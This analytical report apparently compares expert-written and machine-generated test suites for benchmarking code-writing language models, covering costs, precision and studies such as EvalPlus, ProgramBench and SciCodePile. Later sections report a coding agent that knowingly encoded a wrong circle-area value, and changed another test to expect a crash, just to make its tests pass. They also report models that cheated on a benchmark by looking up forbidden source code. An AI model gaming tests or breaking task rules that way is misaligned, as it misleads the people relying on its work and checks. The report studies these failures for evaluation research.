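| Assumption | Hours to build the suite | Evaluations to break even, one rater | Evaluations to break even, 2.5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 75 | 23 | 9 |
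| A second person checks every task | 125 | 38 | 15 |
| 10% of tasks need rewriting | 82.5 | 25 | 10 |
| 30% of tasks need rewriting | 97.5 | 29 | 12 |
| A second person checks, and 30% need rewriting | 147.5 | 44 | 18 |
| Test writers earn twice as much as graders | 75 | 45 | 18 |
| Graders earn twice as much as test writers | 75 | 11 | 5 |
| Grading takes ten minutes | 75 | 18 | 7 |

If test writers and graders earn the same hourly pay, the rate doesn't affect the break-even point, because it changes both costs by the same factor. If they earn different amounts, the break-even point changes in proportion to the ratio of their pay. Tests are therefore especially good value when a data scientist can write them but grading the results by hand would require a more expensive specialist.

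In ORCA, a second reviewer's checks added two thirds to the time for a project and three quarters to the time for a short task. The reviewers ran both wrong programs and valid alternatives through the tests, and wrote new tests for edge cases. Agreement between annotators was 93.2% on short tasks and 89.7% on projects before senior experts settled the disputes.

The repair rates are also realistic. *APEX-Agents* (2026) is a benchmark of work done by consultants, bankers and lawyers. Experts who had not written or reviewed its tasks did 96 of them from scratch, taking an average of 1.37 hours per task, and found a minor fault in 10%. The higher rate is OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro. A thorough reviewer adds to the initial cost but should reduce later repairs, so the fifth row of the table is probably too pessimistic.

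If an error found after models have been scored is only in a test, the evaluator can fix it and regrade the saved programs in minutes. Correcting the specification takes longer because every model has to write a new program, and the new scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

### How long a suite stays useful

A suite has to reach its break-even point of 23 evaluations before it leaks or becomes too easy. That would take almost two years for a team that evaluates one new version of its system each month, and about a month for a team that tests every working day.

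If a suite leaks after ten evaluations, its 75 hours come to 7.5 hours per evaluation. That is more than the 3.3 hours for one human rater but less than the 8.3 hours for 2.5 raters.

Between 2024 and mid-2026, the best models went from failing most SciCode problems to solving most of them, partly because of the corrections. Models had more room to improve on ORCA when Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 56.9% of the short tasks and 33.7% of the projects. But its score on the projects rose to 45.0% when they had it reason about what the code was for before translating it. Newer models probably score higher.

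Publishing a suite lets more people benefit from the work of writing it, but makes the tests more likely to leak into training data. Even a private suite may leak if the evaluator sends its questions to an outside company's model. Heydari and colleagues chose Google's own Gemini partly to ensure that their test data did not enter a future training set. An evaluator can also replace a suite a few tasks at a time. At three hours per task, five new tasks would take 15 hours.

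### More tests per task or more tasks

Tests within a task tend to pass or fail together, so extra tests add less precision than their number suggests. Suppose that each task takes *s* hours for the specification and reference solution, and each test takes another *t* hours. If two tests in the same task have a correlation of ρ, the number of tests per task that gives the most precise pass rate for a fixed budget is

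$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{t}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

The number of tests for a task should increase with the amount of work required before anyone writes the first one, and decrease the more often the tests pass or fail together.

Heydari and colleagues don't break down their three hours by step. If the specification and reference solution took two hours and the seven tests took one, a correlation of 0.3 would give an optimum of about six tests per task. If the specification and solution took one hour and the tests took two, the optimum would be about three. The suite's average of seven tests per task is at least as many as precision requires.

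Under the first split, an expert could use 25 more hours to either double the number of tests per task or add eight new tasks. Doubling the tests would reduce the standard error by about 6%, while adding the tasks would reduce it by about 13%. Adding tasks helps even more if the score counts a task only when the code passes every test, because each task then gives just one result.

However, a precise score can still be wrong, because existing test suites may accept faulty programs. Adding one well-chosen test, such as the edge-case test for the question about short nights, can prevent this, but adding new tasks does not.

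The choice of inputs often matters more than their number. In *UniCode*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models write tests for programming-contest problems, with 20 random inputs, 20 designed to expose slow or fragile programs, and 10 small but tricky ones. Removing the 20 random inputs would have raised GPT-5's score by 2.3 percentage points, while removing the 10 tricky ones would have raised it by 8.9. Nearly all the models tested showed the same pattern.

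Planted faults can help an expert decide whether to write another test for a task or move on to a new one. If a realistic fault passes every test for the task, the expert should write a test that catches it. Once the suite catches all the faults the expert can think of, another test will probably repeat an existing check, so the time is better spent on a new task.

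## Expert-written suites against larger automatically generated ones

The experts who built the wearable-data suite took about three hours per task and wrote about seven tests for each. Software can write tests much faster. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote tests for whole software projects, averaging 47 tests per project in about two minutes.

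Software can generate inputs almost without limit, but it also needs a source of expected answers. The main methods differ mostly in what that source is:

| Method | Source of the inputs | Source of the expected answers | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying known inputs | Changes to existing test inputs | A reference solution | The tests repeat mistakes in the solution |
| Property-based testing | Random values of the right type | A general rule, or agreement with a trusted function | Random values may miss rare conditions |
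| Recording behaviour | Trials of an existing program | Whatever that program returns | The tests treat the program's bugs as correct |
| Model-written tests from a description | A language model | The model's reading of the description | The model misreads or miscalculates |
| Model-written tests from code | A language model | The model's reading of the code | The tests confirm what the code already does |

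### Varying the inputs of existing tests

ChatGPT wrote a function equivalent to the one below for a HumanEval problem, and it passed the hand-written tests:

```python
def common(a, b):
    """List the distinct items that a and b share, smallest first."""
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function sorts the common elements, but its last line turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python sets don't keep their items in order. It correctly returns [2, 3] for [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], but it returns the unsorted list [8, 1, 6] when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

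The answer was correct by luck. Python's usual implementation stores a small set of whole numbers in eight slots and chooses each number's slot by its remainder after division by eight. So 2 and 3 come out in order, while 8 goes into slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6. Any numbers from 0 to 7 come out sorted, and a person writing short examples is likely to choose small numbers.

Liu, Xia and colleagues, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), exposed the error with EvalPlus, a system that adds inputs to existing tests. EvalPlus shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs, and asks for interesting new ones. EvalPlus then makes many small changes to those inputs according to their type, such as repeating an item in a list. Rules for each problem remove inputs that the specification doesn't allow. EvalPlus runs the reference solution on each remaining input and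 uses its output as the expected answer.

Liu and colleagues counted an average of 9.6 tests per problem in HumanEval and 764.1 in HumanEval+, their enlarged version. They tested 26 models on both. Scores fell by up to 19.3% in pass@1 and 28.9% in pass@100 on the enlarged version. Two openly available models beat ChatGPT on HumanEval+ but not on HumanEval, so the missing tests had also affected the ranking. These scores are now dated, but they show that hand-written tests can be too few even for simple functions.

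Most of the added tests were redundant, however. Liu and colleagues also made a smaller version averaging 16.1 tests per problem, about 2% of the full number. They chose tests that together still ran the same code and caught the same planted faults and wrong programs.

#### Mistakes in the reference solution

EvalPlus depends on the reference solutions being right, and Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's, equal to 11% of its problems. One solution was supposed to check whether a date is valid:

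```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so this condition is true whenever the day is above 30, in any month. The solution therefore rejected 31 December 1999. It needed brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30`.

A mistake like this doesn't affect scores unless a test exercises it. But if a generator adds hundreds of dates and takes the expected answers from the faulty solution, every valid date on the 31st becomes a test that rejects correct programs. Adding inputs can therefore reduce false acceptance while increasing false rejection. Liu and colleagues corrected the solutions they knew to be wrong before releasing HumanEval+.

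### Checking random inputs

*Property-based testing* generates random inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them. The metamorphic relations for `weekly_trend` are rules of this kind.

In *CODE2BENCH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method on functions from public software projects, but they checked only that the generated program returned the same output as the original function. Their expected answers therefore come from a reference solution, as in EvalPlus. They generated about 500 inputs for each of 660 tasks in Python and Java. They kept a task only if its inputs ran every branch of the original function, which removed weak sets of inputs and functions that were hard to test in isolation.

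Ten models wrote programs for the tasks. On the Python tasks that needed no outside libraries, an average of 6.94% of the programs passed at least 98% of the tests but not all. Zhang and colleagues argue that smaller suites would have accepted these programs. That is mostly right for a small suite of random tests, since a program that fails on 2% of inputs has an 85% chance of passing eight such tests. But a small suite that included one well-chosen edge case could catch the same mistake.

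Some of the 6.94% may also be correct programs. The original function determines the expected answer for every input, including odd ones that the task description doesn't mention. A program that handles such an input differently, but reasonably, fails the task.

Random inputs can also miss the most important part of a function. Suppose a generator tests the question about short nights with tables of 100 usable nights, and each night's sleep is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24 hours. About one night in six is shorter than four hours, so a typical table has about 17 short nights, but the function requires 30. Only about one table in 1,500 has that many. With 500 tables, there is a 71% chance that none does, in which case a program that always reports insufficient data would pass every test.

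Zhang and colleagues' rule about branches would expose this problem, because the lines that compare the two groups would never run. The rule would also require dropping the task from the benchmark, but an expert who knows why the minimum is there can write a longer table instead.

### Recording what an existing program does

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which Meta released in May, uses tests built from the behaviour of 200 existing programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The model under test receives a program it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

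To create the tests, another AI agent ran each original program on many inputs and wrote down the results as assertions. It could read the source code, and it kept adding tests to reach lines that earlier tests had not run. The benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

Recorded tests can check very little, for example only that a program finished normally. Yang and colleagues therefore used software that flagged weak assertions for the agent to rewrite. This cut the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. They then deleted any test that the dummy still passed or that the original program failed.

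On a sample of 100 programs, the generated tests ran an average of 79.7% of the source lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. But for the 12 projects whose developers had written suites for the program as a whole, the developers' tests ran more of the lines, 66.1% compared with 62.2% for the generated tests.

Recording a program's output suits this benchmark because the task is to copy the program, including its bugs. It works less well for checking whether an analysis is right. If someone recorded the output of a health app that matched sleep to the wrong day, any new program would have to make the same mistake to pass the tests.

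People also disagree about whether the tests are fair. A forum post, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, argues that the hidden tests make the benchmark impossible. Yang and colleagues had already argued that a model can discover any expected behaviour by running the original program. They audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option.

But a model may not think to try every behaviour that it could discover, and a task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test. If a program had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, its chance of passing them all would be

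$$0.99^{770} \approx 0.0004$$

Real tests are not independent, so the true chance would be higher. Still, all-or-nothing scoring is very strict when the suite is very large. None of the nine models Yang and colleagues tested solved any task, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks. Those models are now several releases old.

Large suites can also count the same behaviour many times. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the company's page about its own 50-task version, describes extra steps to remove duplicate tests, along with checks for unfair tasks and ways to cheat. People make the final decision on which tasks to accept.

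### Tests written by language models

A model can write tests from a description of what the code should do, from the code itself, or from both. If it sees incorrect code, it may record that code's wrong output as the expected answer.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment with short functions in which this lowered the fault detection rate from 25% to about 14%. It also points out that such a test passes and covers the faulty code, so it does well on the usual checks for generated tests.

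In *regression testing*, tests are meant to copy the code's current behaviour, because developers assume that the code works now and want to know if a later change breaks it. For that purpose, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage and mutation scores can indicate how well a model's tests catch real bugs. But an evaluator scoring generated code can't assume that the code is right.

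One remedy is to hide the code from the model that writes the expected answers. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) keeps the input of a generated test, deletes the expected answer, and asks a model to supply a new one from the task description alone. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried something similar with five models and ten real bugs from a Java library. As intended, the models' expected results matched the written requirements more closely than they matched the program, but their accuracy varied greatly across bugs and models.

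#### Measurements from 2025

*Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 models write tests for 3,909 Python functions. Each function had a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10, or roughly ten or more independent paths through the code. The researchers left out functions whose tests they found in a large public collection of code, because models might have memorised those tests. They called the benchmark ULT, for "UnLeakedTestbench", and put the excluded functions in a companion set, PLT.

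| Benchmark | Accuracy of the tests | Branches run | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULT (no known leaks) | 41.3% | 30.2% | 40.2% |
| PLT (leaked tests) | 47.1% | 40.1% | 50.8% |
| TestEval (210 programming puzzles) | 91.8% | 82.0% | 49.7% |

On ULT, fewer than half of the models' tests were correct on average, and the tests caught about 40% of the planted faults. The mutation score was more than ten points higher on the leaked functions. Memorization probably explains part of that difference, though the two sets contain different functions, which may also differ in difficulty.

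Even on the puzzles, where nine in ten tests were correct, the tests caught only half of the planted faults, since a test can be correct and still check very little.

Huang and colleagues also found that models that wrote better code for the ULT functions tended to write better tests for them (correlation 0.79). This suggests that a model that can't write a specialist analysis correctly may not be able to test it well either.

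#### Coding agents in 2026

The models in Pasternak and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, did much better. The researchers took 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, removed the developers' tests, and asked three coding agents to write new ones. The agents could run their tests and revise them. The last column below gives the share of tests that still passed after the researchers emptied the body of every function.

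| Author of the tests | Planted faults caught | Lines run | Tests that passed on empty functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 81.8% | 92.6% | 13.5% |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 77.6% | 91.3% | 12.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.4% | 87.3% | 8.1% |
| The projects' developers | 62.5% | 76.2% | 10.7% |

On the Python projects alone, the agents caught between 79% and 89% of the planted faults, about twice the ULT average. The figures are not strictly comparable, because ULT contains only complicated functions and the agents worked on whole projects. But better models and being able to run the tests probably account for much of the difference.

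The agents' lead shrank as projects grew. On projects with 5,000 to 10,000 lines of code, Codex did about as well as the developers. Part of the agents' lead also came from writing more tests. Claude Code's tests each ran 2.2 lines of the project's code on average, compared with 8.5 for developers' tests and 11.6 for Codex's.

The quality of model-generated tests can also depend on how familiar the code is to the model. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) reports that model-generated tests ran 79.3% of the lines of unmodified programs, but their quality fell substantially once the researchers changed the code.

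#### When an agent recognises an error and keeps it

Mutation scores can't show whether the expected answers are right, because they treat the existing code as correct. A geometry library in Pasternak and colleagues' study calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². Codex noticed, and its written reasoning described the formula as a known issue. Its final test was nevertheless:

```python
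assert CircularCurve(radius=2).area == pytest.approx(8 * np.pi)
```

The area of a circle with radius 2 is 4π, so this test rejects a correct program. It would also improve the suite's mutation score, because it fails after almost any change to the formula. If one of the planted changes happened to correct the formula, the test would fail then too, and that failure would also raise the score.

The agent's instructions help explain the result. It was not allowed to change the library's code and could stop only when every test passed. A test that required 4π would have failed, so the agent could either accept the wrong value or leave the area untested.

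In another project, Codex first wrote a test that expected a clear error message about missing data. The program instead crashed with an unrelated arithmetic error, and Codex changed the test to expect that crash. Pasternak and colleagues found failures of these kinds in 75 of 675 Codex runs (11.1%). They studied only Codex's reasoning, so the rate for the other agents is unknown.

They then gave Codex more detailed instructions on 41 projects, telling it to take expected results from a stated requirement, a general rule or an independent calculation, and to measure its coverage. The mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%. The published measures for this experiment don't include wrong expected answers, so it isn't clear whether those became less common.

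### How the two approaches compare

None of these studies compared tests written by domain experts with generated tests for the same specialist tasks by running both suites on programs known to be right or wrong. The table gives a judgement on each point and the closest available comparison.

| Point of comparison | Which approach does better | Closest direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Generated | None needed, since anyone can count them |
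| Tests per task | Generated | None needed |
| Statistical precision | Generated, if it adds tasks and not just tests | None needed, since it follows mainly from the number of tasks |
| False acceptance | Generated for general programming, unclear for specialist work | HumanEval and HumanEval+ |
| False rejection | Unclear | None |
| Renewal after a leak | Generated | None |
| Specialist fields | Expert-written | None |

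#### Size and precision

The wearable-data suite has 25 tasks with about seven tests each. Code2Bench has 660 tasks with about 500 tests each, and ProgramBench has 200 tasks with a median of 770 tests per task. SciCode, an expert-written benchmark with many scientists contributing, is larger than the wearable-data suite but still has only 80 main problems.

More tasks make a score more precise. On 217 of Code2Bench's Python tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 33.6% to 46.5%. With the same score on only 25 tasks, the interval would run from about 21% to 59%. More tests per task don't have this effect. HumanEval+ has 80 times as many tests as HumanEval, which makes it harder to pass, but its scores are hardly more precise because it has the same 164 problems.

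#### False acceptance and false rejection

EvalPlus is good evidence that generated inputs can catch wrong programs that pass hand-written tests. But HumanEval's problems are simple and require no specialist knowledge, and each has only a handful of hand-written tests. The results don't show how generated inputs would compare with a suite whose authors had looked hard for edge cases.

Pasternak and colleagues' results also favour generated tests, but their human baseline was the tests each project already had. The developers wrote those to maintain their own software, not to measure a model, and probably stopped when they thought they had enough.

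Model-generated tests may also be best at catching the mistakes models make. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that test suites built mainly from model-generated material missed many errors in programs written by people, such as faulty logic and numbers too large for the computer to store. This matters less if the suite will only grade code from models, although different models can make different mistakes.

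*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) comes closest to measuring both false acceptances and false rejections. It uses programming-contest problems, for which the contest websites give an official verdict on each program. *Precision* is the share of programs passing the generated tests that are correct, so false acceptances lower it. *Recall* is the share of correct programs that pass, so false rejections lower it. The new tests scored higher on both measures than two older test collections. However, the study treats the official verdicts as the truth, so it can't show whether generated tests are ever better than the official ones.

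The evidence doesn't clearly show which approach rejects fewer correct programs. Expert-written tests can be too strict, as many of SciCode's were. Generated suites can also reject correct programs, because the reference solution is faulty or because the tests require behaviour that isn't in the problem description. Generators usually discard any test that the reference solution fails, which ensures that the reference solution passes, but other correct programs may still fail.

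#### Renewal and specialist fields

Automatic generation has a clear advantage when a benchmark leaks into training data. Zhang and colleagues built Code2Bench only from code added after May 2025, which is later than the training cutoff of every model tested. They can repeat the process with newer code for newer models. Replacing the 25 wearable-data tasks by hand would take another 75 hours.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97% on HumanEval and 40.1% on Code2Bench's self-contained Python tasks. Leaks of HumanEval problems into training data can't explain the whole difference, because Code2Bench's functions are also nearly three times as long as HumanEval's on average.

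Writing new tests for existing code protects a benchmark less than using new code does, because the solution may still be public. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access on ProgramBench, a panel of AI judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly for looking up the original source code, which the instructions explicitly forbade. The main benchmark therefore blocks internet access, but that can't remove what a model has already memorised.

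Experts have the advantage in specialist fields, mainly because most test generators need existing code. A generator can produce 500 tests for a function that somebody has already written and trusts. Heydari and colleagues started with users' questions and written plans, but no trusted programs that answered those questions. People had to decide what each question meant and write reference solutions before software could have generated any tests from them.

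Automatic selection also tends to remove more specialised code. Zhang and colleagues discarded functions that depended on other code in the same project, since these are hard to test alone. In scientific software, such functions may contain much of the knowledge that an evaluator wants to test.

### Combining generated tests with expert review

A project can combine the two approaches. *Automated Test Suite Enhancement Using Large Language Models with Few-shot Prompting* (Chudic and Çalıklı, 2026) describes an experiment that gave an older GPT-4 model example tests from different sources. Examples written by people led to better coverage and more correct tests than examples from a model or a traditional test generator. A few expert tests may therefore help a model write the rest, although the experiment used general programming exercises.

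In other projects, a model writes the tests and experts then check them. How many errors the experts catch depends on what they compare the tests with.

#### *Imaging-101*

*Imaging-101* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) contains 57 tasks about reconstructing images from indirect measurements, as a CT scanner does from X-rays. The tasks come from six fields, including astronomy, medicine and earth science. Twelve experts took part, two from each field. Nine were senior doctoral students and three had doctorates.

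Each task began with a published paper and its code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first had to get the code running and reproduce a figure or number from the paper or the original software. It then reorganised the code into standard steps, recorded the inputs and outputs of each function during a run, and turned these records into unit tests.

One expert built each task with this help, and a second expert from the same field checked it independently. If they disagreed, they discussed and revised the task until they agreed. They compared the reproduced result with the original publication, read and ran the code, and could reject the task.

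Comparing the output with a published result is the most valuable part of this process, because it gives the experts a reference other than the code's own output. If Claude Code had left out a unit conversion while reorganising the code, the final image would probably have looked wrong or failed to match the paper.

The check is weaker for mistakes that have little effect on the published result. If the original code handles an unusual input badly and the recorded run never used such an input, the tests don't cover the mistake. If the run did use one but the error hardly changed the final image, the recorded test may require the wrong value.

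For functions with predictable outputs, the tests compare numbers, with a relative tolerance between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻² depending on the task. For functions that use random numbers, they check statistical properties such as the shape of the output and its average. This avoids rejecting programs that draw random numbers in a different order, but it can let serious errors through. For example, an image with its pixels shuffled has the same shape, average and variance as the original.

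#### SciCodePile

In *SCICODEPILE*, Sun, Fan and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on models. They collected code from 37,737 public scientific repositories and selected Python functions that could run on their own. GPT-5 wrote descriptions of the functions, and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote tests from the descriptions and the original code. They kept 200 tasks whose original function passed its tests. The tasks average 7.3 assertions each, about as many as the tests per task in the wearable-data suite.

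Sun and colleagues looked over all 200 tasks, and two reviewers with expertise in computational science and software engineering examined a random sample of 40 more closely. The reviewers checked that the tests covered the description's main requirements, that the original function passed, and that everything ran. They judged 34 fully sound. The other six had minor faults, such as a missing edge case or an assertion that accepted too much. A few tasks needed small repairs to their setup, such as adding a missing import.

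Six of the 40 tasks reviewed (15%) were faulty, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%. The reviewers found no serious faults, but if 12 of the 200 tasks had serious faults, a random sample of 40 would miss all 12 about 6% of the time.

The reviewers agreed on 38 of the 40 tasks. Sun and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.92, but with 34 tasks in one category and six in the other, kappa should be about 0.8. This is still good agreement, but it shows only that the reviewers applied the same standard, not that the standard was strict enough.

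The review could find gaps between a description and its tests. It was less suited to finding a scientific mistake in the original function, because the description and the tests both came from that function and would match it. The review procedure also did not include running other correct programs, which is the most direct way to find tests that are too strict. The best of the tested models, GPT-5.4-mini, solved only 12.3% of the tasks on the first attempt, and without such a check it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the models and how much from the tests.

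The tasks also leave out part of the specialist work. To make the tests easy to run, Sun and colleagues replaced external libraries with *stubs*, stand-ins that return prepared values. If a program passes the wrong units, a real chemistry library might return an obviously impossible result, but a stub could return the same value as it would for the right units.

#### Directing the experts' attention

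Even thorough expert review can miss faults, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

Software can help experts choose which cases to check first. For the wearable-data suite, a generator could make thousands of tables and run the experts' 25 reference solutions and several models' programs on them. An expert could start with the tables on which the programs for a task disagree, work out the right answer from the plan, and then correct the reference solution, clarify the docstring or add a new test.

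This would use the experts' time on the cases most likely to reveal a mistake. It would not catch a mistake that all the programs share, such as matching sleep to the wrong day.
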